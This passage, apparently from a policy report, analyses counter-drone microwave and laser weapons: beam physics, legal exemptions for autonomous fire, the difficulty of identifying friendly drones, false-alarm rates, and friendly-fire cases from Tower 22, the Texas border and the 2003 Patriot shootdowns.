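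People who would base the permitted level of autonomy on a weapon's effects have trouble classifying a microwave weapon. Like a jammer, it fires no bullets or fragments, but switching it off doesn't restore a drone whose flight computer has burned out or that has already hit the ground.

### Power, distance and beam width

The power reaching each square meter at a distance *R* from the weapon is:

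S = PG ÷ (4πR²)

*P* is the transmitted power in watts, *R* is in meters, and *G* is the antenna's gain, which is how many times stronger the beam is along its center than it would be if the antenna spread the same power evenly in all directions. The electric field, which drives current through a drone's wiring, is:

E = √(377 × S)

The result is in volts per meter, and 377 ohms is a constant for radio waves in open air. GAO says microwave weapons can produce more than 100 megawatts. The table assumes 100 megawatts, a gain of 300 and a beam ten degrees wide.

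| Distance | Power per square meter | Electric field | Width of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 38,000 watts | 3,800 volts per meter | 44 m |
| 500 m | 9,500 watts | 1,900 volts per meter | 87 m |
| 1 km | 2,400 watts | 950 volts per meter | 175 m |
| 2 km | 600 watts | 470 volts per meter | 350 m |

This beam fills about eight million cubic meters of air out to one kilometer. A narrower beam would need a larger antenna, because a beam's width in degrees is roughly 51 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At one gigahertz, where the wavelength is 30 centimeters, a ten-degree beam needs an antenna 1.5 meters wide. A two-degree beam, 35 meters across at one kilometer, would need one nearly eight meters wide.

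This matters because the Army is moving toward smaller, mobile weapons. Andy Lowery, chief executive of the manufacturer Epirus, says the medium version of its Leonidas weapon has about a third of the large version's power and range, according to The Vanguard USA's *Epirus*. The formulas fit his figures if the medium antenna has a third as many transmitters, since both power and gain would then fall to a third. But with the same frequency and antenna shape, its beam would be about 1.7 times as wide in each direction, so it would be worse at sparing drones near the target.

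### How the pulse enters a drone

Some of the energy enters through the drone's control and navigation antennas, which engineers call the front door. More enters through the back door, meaning motor leads, battery cables and circuit-board tracks that act as unintended antennas.

A wire picks up the most energy when it is about half a wavelength long and parallel to the electric field. At one gigahertz, half a wavelength is 15 centimeters, a plausible length for a motor lead in a quadcopter's arm. In a field of 950 volts per meter, that wire could develop about 90 volts, while many flight-control chips run on 3.3 volts.

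The damage depends on how much of that voltage reaches a chip and for how long. A weak pulse may corrupt data and make the flight computer restart, while a stronger one may burn out a transistor. Even a restart can bring down a quadcopter, which stays level only because its computer constantly adjusts the motors. A fixed-wing drone may glide until its computer restarts and then fly on.

Two drones of the same size can respond very differently to a microwave pulse. Metal and carbon-fiber casings block part of the field, and filters on the wires keep out more. The drone's angle also matters. Its wires pick up less energy when they aren't aligned with the field, so the same drone might survive one pulse but not the next.

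### Why the edge is uncertain

Suppose the toughest drones nearby fail at 900 volts per meter and the most fragile at 300. The weapon in the table would stop the toughest out to about 1.1 kilometers and the most fragile out to about 3.2 kilometers. A crew that wanted to be sure of stopping a tough enemy drone a kilometer away would endanger a fragile friendly drone two kilometers behind it.

The beam also weakens gradually toward its sides. Engineers usually measure a beam's width between the points where its power falls to half, and at those points the field is still 71 percent as strong as in the center. Antennas also emit weaker beams to the sides, called side lobes. A side lobe with a fifth of the main beam's field would hit a friendly drone 200 meters away as hard as the main beam would hit a target one kilometer away. Reflections from the ground can nearly double the field in one place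 and nearly cancel it in another.

A line on the operator's screen marking the edge of the beam would therefore show where the risk falls below some chosen level. Only thorough testing of many drone models could establish where to draw that line, and little of this testing is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (2018) quotes the Congressional Research Service as calling public examination of microwave programs "problematic" because most are classified.

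### Tests of THOR and Leonidas

The Air Force Research Laboratory tested its own microwave weapon, THOR (Tactical High-power Operational Responder), at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico on April 5, 2023. The War Zone's *THOR Microwave Anti-Drone System Downs Swarms In Test* describes it as a containerized weapon for short-range defense. Rogers writes in the laboratory's own account, *AFRL conducts swarm technology demonstration*, that a captain aimed it at a swarm of "numerous" drones. The program manager called THOR "exceptionally effective," but the account doesn't give the number of drones, the distances or the failure rate.

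That account does not mention friendly drones either. They would have been hard to protect, because THOR has a wide beam on a fast-moving mount and fired almost continuously during the attack. The laboratory had also demonstrated THOR in February 2021 and tested it overseas over the following year, according to Popular Science's *The Air Force used microwave energy to take down a drone swarm*.

The Army chose a different weapon, derived from Epirus's Leonidas, and Epirus delivered four prototypes between November 2023 and March 2024. Soldiers then operated them in a month of Army engineering tests against single drones and swarms flying increasingly complex patterns, Microwave Journal reports. Epirus said the tests validated the weapon's effectiveness, according to Defense Daily.

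A clearer result came in June 2026, when Hegseth visited a demonstration at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Operators fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones, and all 12 fell, according to Scoles in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (2026). This is good evidence that the weapon can stop a small swarm. It doesn't show whether the weapon can spare friendly drones, because every drone fell and Scoles doesn't mention any friendly ones.

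The demonstration with the most detailed public results took place at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on August 26, 2025. Epirus (2025) says that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones it faced, 49 of them with one pulse. *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), by Axios, the only news outlet present, also reports that the weapon disabled 49 quadcopters at once, so the result doesn't rest on the company's word alone. But Epirus ran the event, and its release gives neither distances nor power levels. The 49 drones are also weaker evidence than 49 separate trials, because one pulse disabled them all.

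The company used the 2022 version of Leonidas and expects a newer one to more than double the range. That would also more than double the distance at which friendly drones are at risk, if they are as vulnerable as the targets.

### Sparing one drone and hitting another

In one scenario at Camp Atterbury, two drones flew close together and an audience member chose the one on the right as the target. Leonidas brought it down and left the other unaffected. Neither drone was designated as friendly, but the result bears directly on whether the weapon can spare friendly drones. Epirus credits "software-defined, precision-controlled waveforms," but aim may have mattered more. If the two drones were the same model at the same angle, changing the waveform alone could not reliably have spared one of them, so the field must have been weaker at the unaffected drone.

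Sparing a nearby friendly drone in this way becomes harder with distance. Two drones flying side by side, 20 meters apart, are separated by almost six degrees when viewed from 200 meters away, but by only about one degree from one kilometer. At that distance, a ten-degree beam centered on one would cover both. Epirus says it kept to the site's range restrictions and arranged the event for in-person viewing, which suggests the distances were fairly short.

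A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because a weapon that spared the neighboring drone only half the time would have had an even chance of passing. Epirus then shot down the surviving drone too, which made it harder to learn whether the first pulse had done hidden damage.

A crew has several other ways to protect friendly drones:

| Method | Main difficulty | Evidence from these tests |
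|---|---|---|
| Steer the beam away | Friendly drones must be far enough to the side | Leonidas hit three drones on one side, then three on the other, and once spared a nearby drone |
| Switch off over friendly positions | The software needs every friendly drone's current position | Leonidas dropped one drone inside a preset safe zone, but nobody reported a test with friendly drones |
| Wait for a gap | Attackers keep approaching | None with friendly drones |
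| Choose a frequency | Friendly and enemy drones may have the same wiring | Epirus claims control over waveforms but has not isolated their effect |
| Harden friendly drones | Shielding adds weight, and antennas still need openings | None |
| Clear the airspace | The base loses its own drones when it may need them | None needed to show that absent drones are safe |

Electronic steering uses an antenna made of many small transmitters. If each one sends its wave slightly later than the one beside it, the waves reinforce each other at an angle, and changing the delays swings the beam without moving the antenna. The delays can also make the waves nearly cancel in the direction of a friendly drone. This works best outside the main beam, because canceling the waves inside it would also protect enemy drones close to the friendly one. Epirus did not say whether electronics or a moving mount turned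 the beam between the two groups at Camp Atterbury.

Waiting for a friendly drone to clear the beam gives an attacker time to get closer. At one kilometer, a friendly quadcopter flying at 15 meters a second takes about 12 seconds to cross the beam. An attacker flying at 40 meters a second gets almost 470 meters closer in that time. Waiting makes sense if the crew sees the attack early, but much less sense if the weapon's range is only a few hundred meters.

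Hardening friendly drones could help more. If a casing cut the field inside it to a tenth, a drone 100 meters from the weapon would receive no stronger a field than an unshielded one a kilometer away. But an enemy can harden its drones too, and a crew that raised the power in response would put its own drones back at risk.

Clearing friendly drones from the airspace is the most dependable method, because it doesn't require anyone to know exactly where the beam's effects end. If 20 friendly drones are flying at random bearings around the base, within range and at heights the beam covers, one shot with a ten-degree beam has a 43 percent chance of hitting at least one. Four shots in separate directions have a 90 percent chance.

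Lowery describes the laser as a spear and Leonidas as a shield to be used if a large swarm gets past the laser. That arrangement would let a commander keep friendly drones flying at first and land them before switching to microwaves. The commander would also have to clear the airspace behind the target, where the beam may still be strong enough to disable a fragile drone.

A trial at US bases may provide better evidence. *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon selected Leonidas and three lasers for it in October 2026. The FAA had already found that one laser system posed minimal risk to the national airspace, but that finding doesn't show how risky Leonidas's much wider beam would be. The trial would be far more informative if testers flew friendly drones beside, behind and among the targets and published how many survived.

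### The non-kinetic exemption

Jammers qualify for an exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. If microwave weapons also qualify, the Army could field one that fires automatically without senior review or an operator able to stop it.

"Non-kinetic" is the easier requirement to meet. The Congressional Research Service calls microwave weapons a nonkinetic way to disable electronics, and reports that the Pentagon defines directed-energy weapons as using electromagnetic rather than kinetic energy.

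There are also reasonable arguments that microwave weapons are non-lethal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) describes non-lethal weapons as stopping a target by "means other than gross physical destruction," which fits a pulse that disables a circuit. Under a related department instruction, such weapons should minimize the risk of permanent damage to equipment but need not eliminate it, so a few burned-out chips would not automatically disqualify a microwave weapon.

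The best argument against the exemption is that the weapon's effects may not be reversible, as the 2013 policy expects of non-lethal weapons. An effect is reversible if the target can return to its condition before the attack, which the policy measures by the time and effort that recovery takes. A drone on a workbench can recover from a computer restart, but the weapon restarts the computer to make the drone fall, and a drone that falls 100 meters may never fly again. The weapon may also restart one drone's computer at a kilometer and burn out another's at 200 meters.

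An older policy (Department of Defense, 1996) accepted weapons that had reversible effects, affected objects within their area differently, or both. A weapon that disabled electronics without harming people could have qualified under the second characteristic, but the 2013 policy doesn't include it.

Supporters of the exemption could instead treat the beam as electronic warfare. The 2013 policy excludes electromagnetic "interference" and jamming from its requirements, and Epirus calls its product "weaponized electromagnetic interference." But Epirus's description doesn't determine the weapon's legal category, and the exclusions do not name directed-energy weapons. A pulse meant to destroy a circuit is also quite different from interference that ends when the transmitter stops.

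A further test, in the flow chart of the Department of Defense's autonomy directive, is whether the weapon "only" applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The exemption itself doesn't contain the word "only". A microwave weapon with one setting for restarting computers and another for burning them out might fail this test, even if the crew planned to use only the first.

A microwave weapon meant to make drones crash probably falls outside the exemption. The answer is less clear for a low-power setting that only interrupts a drone's electronics. Falling outside the exemption would not stop a base from using the weapon automatically, because the separate exemption for supervised local defense covers both kinetic and non-kinetic weapons.

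If a person selects the enemy formation before each pulse, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs neither exemption. It would still be semi-autonomous if the beam also brought down a friendly drone, although that loss could count as an unintended engagement under the directive.

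## Whether friendly and civilian small drones can be identified in time

An automatic gun needs targeting criteria that exclude friendly and civilian drones, and a person approving a shot needs more information than a dot on a screen. Software that fires across a whole defended area needs reliable identification most, because nobody checks each target. Jamming first makes a mistake less harmful, but the crew still has to identify the drone before shooting if jamming fails.

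Sensors may identify an object as a drone, and even as a DJI Mavic, without showing who is flying it or why. The Air Force's Air Mobility Command wants to sort intruding drones into "careless, clueless, or criminal," according to *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026), but radar cannot distinguish a real-estate photographer from a spy flying the same model. Harmless drones are also numerous. The Department of Homeland Security estimates that more than 1.7 million registered drones fly in the United States (Fortune, 2026).

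### Small drones on radar

Engineers describe how strongly an object reflects radar by its radar cross section, σ, in square meters. Other things being equal, the distance *R* at which a radar can detect an object depends on the fourth root of that figure:

R₁ ÷ R₂ = (σ₁ ÷ σ₂)^¼

Suppose a light airplane has a radar cross section of one square meter and a small quadcopter has one of 0.01 square meters. A radar that detects the airplane at 16 kilometers will detect the quadcopter at about five. A large bird may reflect about as much as the quadcopter, so a radar sensitive enough to detect small drones also detects birds. Speed doesn't distinguish them well either, because small drones typically fly at 20 to 45 miles an hour, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, and so do many birds.

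Radar software can better distinguish drones from birds by detecting spinning rotors. An object moving toward or away from a radar changes the frequency of the echo. Rotor blades add small, rapid changes, while beating wings add slower ones. But the blades reflect less than the drone's body, so the radar often detects an object well before it can pick out the rotors. Even a clear rotor signature shows only that the object is a drone, not whether it is friendly, civilian or hostile.

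Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota has asked companies for radars that can keep tracking drones when they hover, or that could do so after further development. It also asked that the radars estimate each target's length, which would help a crew tell a quadcopter from a distant airplane.

### What each source of identity proves

Identification friend or foe (IFF) gives the strongest proof that an aircraft is friendly, because a properly encrypted reply is very hard to forge. Large drones such as the MQ-9 can carry the transponder that sends these replies. A two-pound quadcopter has little payload capacity or battery power to spare for one, and troops lose so many quadcopters that an enemy would soon have transponders to study. Thousands of small drones answering queries could also crowd the radio channel that larger aircraft use.

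A missing transponder reply is stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile when a larger share of friendly aircraft can reply. Suppose hostile aircraft never reply and 99 percent of friendly airplanes do. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 100. If only 5 percent of friendly small drones carry transponders, a missing reply multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence. A gun that treated every drone that didn't reply as hostile would fire on nearly all the friendly ones.

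Remote ID, the identity and position broadcast that US civil aviation rules require of most drones, is more useful at home. It also gives the location of the pilot or takeoff point, so a guard can go there and question the pilot. But a hostile pilot can switch the broadcast off or imitate someone else's, so it mostly identifies people who follow the rules. Some harmless drones don't broadcast either, because they are too light for the rule to cover or their equipment has failed. The signal may also carry only a kilometer or two, which a quadcopter flying at 40 miles an hour covers in one or two minutes.

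Friendly units can report their drones' positions over a network, and the defenders' software can match each report to a radar track. The control station usually has its drone's position already, so the drone needs no extra equipment. Delay is the main weakness. A drone flying at 15 meters a second may be 150 meters from the position in a ten-second-old report. If an enemy drone is closer to that position, the software may label the enemy drone as friendly. Jamming can also interrupt the reports or corrupt the positions in them.

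A flight plan or reserved corridor shows only that someone expected a friendly drone there. The 10th Mountain Division's crews relied on such procedures, and militias learned to fly along the corridors. Crews may also mistake a friendly drone for a hostile one if it takes off late, drifts in the wind or belongs to a unit that didn't file a plan.

Receivers can compare a drone's radio signal with a library of known signals. A match can reveal the model and sometimes help locate the pilot. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, told CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, that a team had just caught a drone pilot on a military installation after finding the ground control station. Catching the pilot gives investigators a chance to establish intent, which is rarely clear from a better picture of the drone.

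Congress told the Army in the fiscal 2025 defense act to create or expand a library of drone threats, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a library can't show which side is flying a drone when both use the same commercial model, and it can't identify a drone that uses a modified radio missing from the library or sends no control signal. Ross said in the Department of War's *Joint Task Forces Train on Counter-UASs, Strengthen Homeland Defense* that the military "will not be limited to library-based radio frequency defeat systems." He was talking about stopping drones, but identifying them from a library has the same weakness.

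Cameras can show a drone's shape and perhaps a bomb hanging beneath it. An image classifier, which is software trained on example pictures, then estimates what the object is. If a camera has a two-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, a quadcopter 35 centimeters across would fill about 19 pixels at one kilometer. That may be enough to tell it from a bird in clear weather, but a five-centimeter friendly marking on its side would fill fewer than three pixels. At two kilometers both figures halve, and fog or darkness can make the image useless.

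These sources also take different amounts of time. An IFF reply arrives in a fraction of a second, but small drones usually can't send one. Remote ID drones broadcast about once a second. Turning a camera toward the track and zooming in may take several seconds. Calling a neighboring unit to ask whether it has a drone up may take a minute or more, which is longer than the 17.5 seconds the operator had to decide in the earlier example of a drone detected at 1.5 kilometers.

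### Why most alarms at a quiet base would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when hostile drones are rare. Suppose a base tracks 1,000 harmless objects and five hostile drones over some period. The software flags 98 percent of the hostile drones and mistakenly flags 2 percent of the harmless objects. It raises 20 false alarms and about five true ones, so four alarms in five are wrong. The general formula is:

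share of alarms that are true = (*h* × *d*) ÷ (*h* × *d* + *n* × *f*)

There are *h* hostile drones and *n* harmless objects. The software flags a share *d* of the hostile drones and a share *f* of the harmless objects. In the table, the classifier stays the same and only the traffic changes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Harmless or friendly tracks | Hostile tracks | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
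|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home base in peacetime | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 4.9 | 80% |
| Overseas base under occasional attack | 200 | 20 | 4 | 19.6 | 17% |
| Night raid after the base grounds most of its drones | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 49 | 0.4% |

At the home base, a gun that fired on every alarm would shoot at 20 harmless objects to stop five hostile drones. That would be worthwhile only if letting one hostile drone through did more than four times as much harm as one mistaken shot, which is almost certainly not the case for a drone taking photographs. The crew can also usually wait and look again, which is much better than firing at once or ignoring the alarm.

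Automatic fire is much easier to justify in the night raid. The gun would make a mistaken shot in about one raid in five, while each hostile drone may carry enough explosive to kill people as they sleep. The crew also has less time to look again. The classifier is no better than it was at home, but its alarms are more likely to be correct because the commander has grounded friendly drones and switches to automatic fire only when a raid is likely.

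Even five hostile drones in 1,005 may be too high an estimate for a base in the United States. According to Cory Siskind, a software company founder whom Vincent interviewed, the commander of US Northern Command has said that incursions occur once or twice a day at military installations. Siskind's company sells drone analysis to the Air Force, so she has an interest in the problem seeming large. The commander reportedly couldn't say whether incursions were increasing or more sensors were detecting them. Incursion counts also include flights that aren't attacks. Near the southern border, people reported more than 27,000 drone incursions in 2024, yet experts know of no weaponized cartel drone used inside the United States, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026).

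A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the base adds a camera classifier with the same error rates and fires only when both systems flag a track. If their mistakes are independent, the 20 false alarms at the home base fall to 0.4, and about 8 percent of the remaining alarms are wrong. If the camera repeats half of the radar software's mistakes, ten false alarms remain and two-thirds of the alarms are still wrong. Both systems would probably misidentify friendly quadcopters of the same model the enemy uses.

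Drone traffic in war isn't always as favorable as in the night raid, either. On a battlefield with 300 friendly drones and 30 hostile ones, about 17 percent of the same classifier's alarms would be wrong. If the two sides' drones looked so alike that it flagged half the friendly ones, 84 percent of its alarms would be wrong, and automatic fire would destroy about five friendly drones for every enemy one.

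There is some evidence that air defenders shoot down friendly drones. A Marine officer, Michael Pruden, said that 40 percent of the drones Israel knocked out were friendly, according to a repost of a War Zone article on iSideWith. The repost is a weak source, and it's unclear from his remark how Israel counted. But he plausibly attributed the problem to units launching large numbers of small drones without telling the air defenders, which a more sensitive radar wouldn't solve.

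### The attack on Tower 22

Early accounts of the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, the US base in Jordan, suggested that troops had mistaken the hostile drone for a US surveillance drone returning to the base. Two officials said this the day after the attack, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. The Associated Press, citing a preliminary report, wrote more cautiously that US forces "may have mistaken" one for the other.

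The Army's later investigation gave a different account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a copy, though the Army had withheld more than half of the report. At 5:30 in the morning, the crew in the operations center was watching a US drone finish its flight. A minute later, the screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the friendly drone, with the base's powerful surveillance camera still pointed at it, and at 5:35 the attacking drone hit the living quarters.

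The crew told investigators that they hadn't seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they dismissed as birds or as too far away to matter. They apparently overlooked the attacker rather than mistaking it for the returning US drone. Still, some of the crew said that watching the US drone land may have distracted them, and the militants may have timed the attack to coincide with the landing.

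The crew already knew where the friendly drone was, and they needed something to draw their attention to the other object. A transponder on the friendly drone might have prevented the mistake if they had instead confused the two drones. The base's radars didn't classify objects as drones, so the crew had to notice the track and work out what it was while tired. The investigators also found poor training and confusion about who was responsible for what.

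Even with better identification, the base could not have shot the drone down, because its only counter-drone weapons were electronic. Army Central had denied requests for a system that could shoot drones down and for a better radar. But the crew could have told everyone to take cover, and four minutes was enough time for many people to reach a bunker. A warning also requires much less certainty than a shot. A mistaken warning only disturbs a few hundred people's sleep, so it can make sense to sound the alarm for a track that is only 20 percent likely to be hostile. But too many false warnings would lead people to ignore them.

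The Army responded by cutting the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigning more leaders to the base and adding training. These changes should make a crew more likely to examine an unknown object, but they don't give the crew any new way to identify it.

### The border agency's drone in Texas

In February 2026, soldiers near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, mistakenly shot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, with a laser. Officials confirmed that the drone was small and that the weapon was AeroVironment's LOCUST laser, according to *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026).

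The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) dates the shootdown to Thursday, February 26, but Reuters (2026) and CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* place it on Wednesday, February 25. Wednesday is more likely, because the agencies' joint statement came late on Thursday and described an engagement that had already occurred. DroneXL (2026) put the drone's cost at $30 million, citing congressional aides who spoke to Reuters. That would be an unusual price for a small drone, so the aides may have been thinking of a larger aircraft.

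The military and CBP were working on the same stretch of border, but CBP hadn't told the Pentagon its drone would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The claim seems to come from the Pentagon, since a press report quoted by Briefly attributes it to an anonymous Pentagon official citing an initial assessment. The agencies' joint statement called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace, but did not explain what made it seem threatening.

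If the Pentagon official was right, the soldiers treated missing information as evidence of hostility. They had no friendly flight on record, so an unidentified drone in military airspace looked like an intruder. A person approving the shot would have lacked the same information as an automatic system. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the drone was broadcasting Remote ID or whether anyone called CBP before firing. According to the joint statement, the drone was far from populated areas and no airliners were nearby, so the soldiers may well have had time to call.

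The shot was also the second identification error with this type of laser in two weeks. Altman and Newdick wrote that CBP personnel had earlier fired one at an object they thought was a cartel drone but multiple reports said was a Mylar balloon. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three departments' inspectors general to investigate both incidents together.

The military has since used lasers on the border far more often. The lasers brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks starting in late August, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Officials told the network that the military now coordinates regularly with the Federal Aviation Administration. That should help protect airplanes, but laser crews may still not know where CBP is flying its small drones.

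Nobody has reported that any of the 11 drones was friendly. Texas Public Radio reported that Mexico's Defense Ministry said the first three, on August 25 and 26, belonged to migrant smugglers, while US Northern Command said they belonged to cartel networks. Northern Command called them "hostile" because they supported activities that threatened US personnel. A drone that carries only a camera can therefore count as hostile, though a classifier trained to recognize bombs would not flag it.

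### Marking friendly drones and testing the systems

The Army has bought better IFF equipment, though perhaps not for its smallest drones. In April 2026 it awarded Sagetech Avionics a ten-year contract worth up to $248.5 million for a new transponder, the AN/APX-128, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026). The Army says the transponder is for "U.S. Army Aircraft." Some medium drones may carry it, but quadcopters small enough to fit in a soldier's rucksack probably won't.

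Sharing information may do more to identify other agencies' drones. Ross told CTC Sentinel that the Pentagon needs a common interface for drone defense and that agencies working together in the United States should be able to exchange data. He said that patrol leaders on the southern border asked for a mobile version of the operations center's picture before they asked for a new interceptor. If CBP's drones appeared in that picture, a laser crew could check for them in seconds. But the picture would have to include every agency that flies drones nearby, including the local police, and crews would still have to remember that a drone missing from it may be harmless.

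The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for sensors that could detect Group 1 drones near US installations, and a demonstration was planned at Yuma for spring 2026, according to Military Times (2026). If a domestic base detected more small drones but could not identify them any better, it would mostly track more harmless ones and have more false alarms.

There is little public test data. Within 30 days of its creation in August 2025, Ross's task force ran Operation Clear Horizon, which pitted the services' defenses against drones in Groups 1 to 3. Special forces soldiers who had recently worked in Ukraine and Poland played the attackers. They flew drones by radio, cellular network, satellite navigation and fiber-optic cable, which made for a demanding test of whether the defenses could detect and defeat them. Ross did not say how many friendly drones took part or how often the systems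 misidentified one.

ExecutiveGov's *DroneSec Lands DOW JIATF-401 UxS Threat Intel Contract* reported that the task force has since adopted common testing standards. Ross said the standards should let officials compare one system's results in Nevada with another's in Lithuania. If the standards included tests with friendly drones, hobby drones and birds, testers could publish the false-alarm rate, which matters more than the detection rate at a base where most tracks are harmless.

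A gun that fired by itself at the home base in the example would need a very low false-alarm rate. For 99 alarms in 100 to be right, the software could mistakenly flag only about one harmless track in 20,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to run it on about 60,000 independent harmless tracks without a mistake. A base with 1,000 such tracks a month would need five years to collect that many, although bases could pool their records.

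Testing whether drones are identified correctly requires knowing what each object really was. Siskind told Vincent that troops on some recent deployments logged drone sightings in spreadsheets and turned them into a slide for their commander every day. Air Mobility Command used to send its detections to another agency for two months of analysis. The Air Force has now expanded its deal with Siskind's company by up to $2 million, through early 2028, for software that compares flights across bases. Those records could become useful test data if crews also entered who was flying each drone, but in most cases they may never find out.

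## Whether human supervisors prevent friendly fire: Patriot in 2003 to the Red Sea

When software misidentifies an aircraft, a person who watches the system or approves its shots may be the last safeguard. Few inquiries into lost small drones become public, so the best evidence on how well that safeguard works comes from friendly-fire shootdowns of crewed jets. Investigators have established much of what the air-defense crews saw on their screens before firing, how long they had to decide and what they didn't know.

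The Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes much like those on Phalanx. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three aviators.

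### A false missile over Kuwait

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended toward Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defense. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

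Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew and whether they answered IFF queries. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Crews that set firing criteria for drones also have to choose between broad criteria and ones that match the known threat.

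The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's IFF and got no reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit may not have displayed the fault. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes it needed to check it. Together, the IFF fault and the missing codes are enough to explain why the crew got no reply.

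The crew also had trouble consulting anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider airspace. The board thought a fuller view would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about a minute to decide, more than three times as long as the operator had in the earlier example of a drone detected at 1.5 kilometers. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training did not focus on spotting false alarms. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who considered the practice battles unrealistic. So much happened at once that crews learned just to react.

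If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So even a supervisor with no independent information can help by holding fire while the software collects more data. Engineers could also build in the delay by requiring a track to keep its label for, say, 15 seconds before the weapon may fire. If the threat were real, though, those 15 seconds would take a quarter of the minute available.

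The British summary does not state which mode Patriot was in. It describes the crew as launching the missile, but a US task force later called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic." On either account, people had time to prevent the shot but accepted the software's classification of the target.

The head of RAF Strike Command responded by recommending that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Either change might have saved the Tornado without adding another person to approve Patriot's shots.

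### A second look that failed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this arrangement contributed to the next shootdown, in April.

Radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order led the first available launcher to fire. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot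 Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Nobody had chosen to attack the F/A-18, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged one. An IFF query of the track probably wouldn't have helped, because the track did not come from the F/A-18. An interceptor drone that locks on after launch could also hit a friendly aircraft that nobody chose to attack.

Keeping the launchers on standby appeared to ensure human approval, since none could fire without an order. In semi-automatic mode, a ready launcher would have waited for further authorization, but in automatic mode, readying it also authorized it to fire. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The directive now requires a clear interface, which for a base gun on standby could include a warning beside the ready button that the gun will fire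 at once.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding hindsight bias. The case complicates the argument that human approval makes someone answerable for a shot, because the Army blamed the director for failing to stop a missile the director had never meant to launch.

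In the third Patriot incident of the war, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which attacked a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, adds that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Neither account mentions any deaths or gives the Patriot's mode, the state of the jet's IFF or the time its pilot had, and the panel's full report is secret. The Patriot never fired, but its mistaken track endangered its own crew, and the pilot who fired had also misidentified the target.

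### How crews came to trust Patriot

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, blames the Army more than the crews. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and tracks are more ambiguous. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

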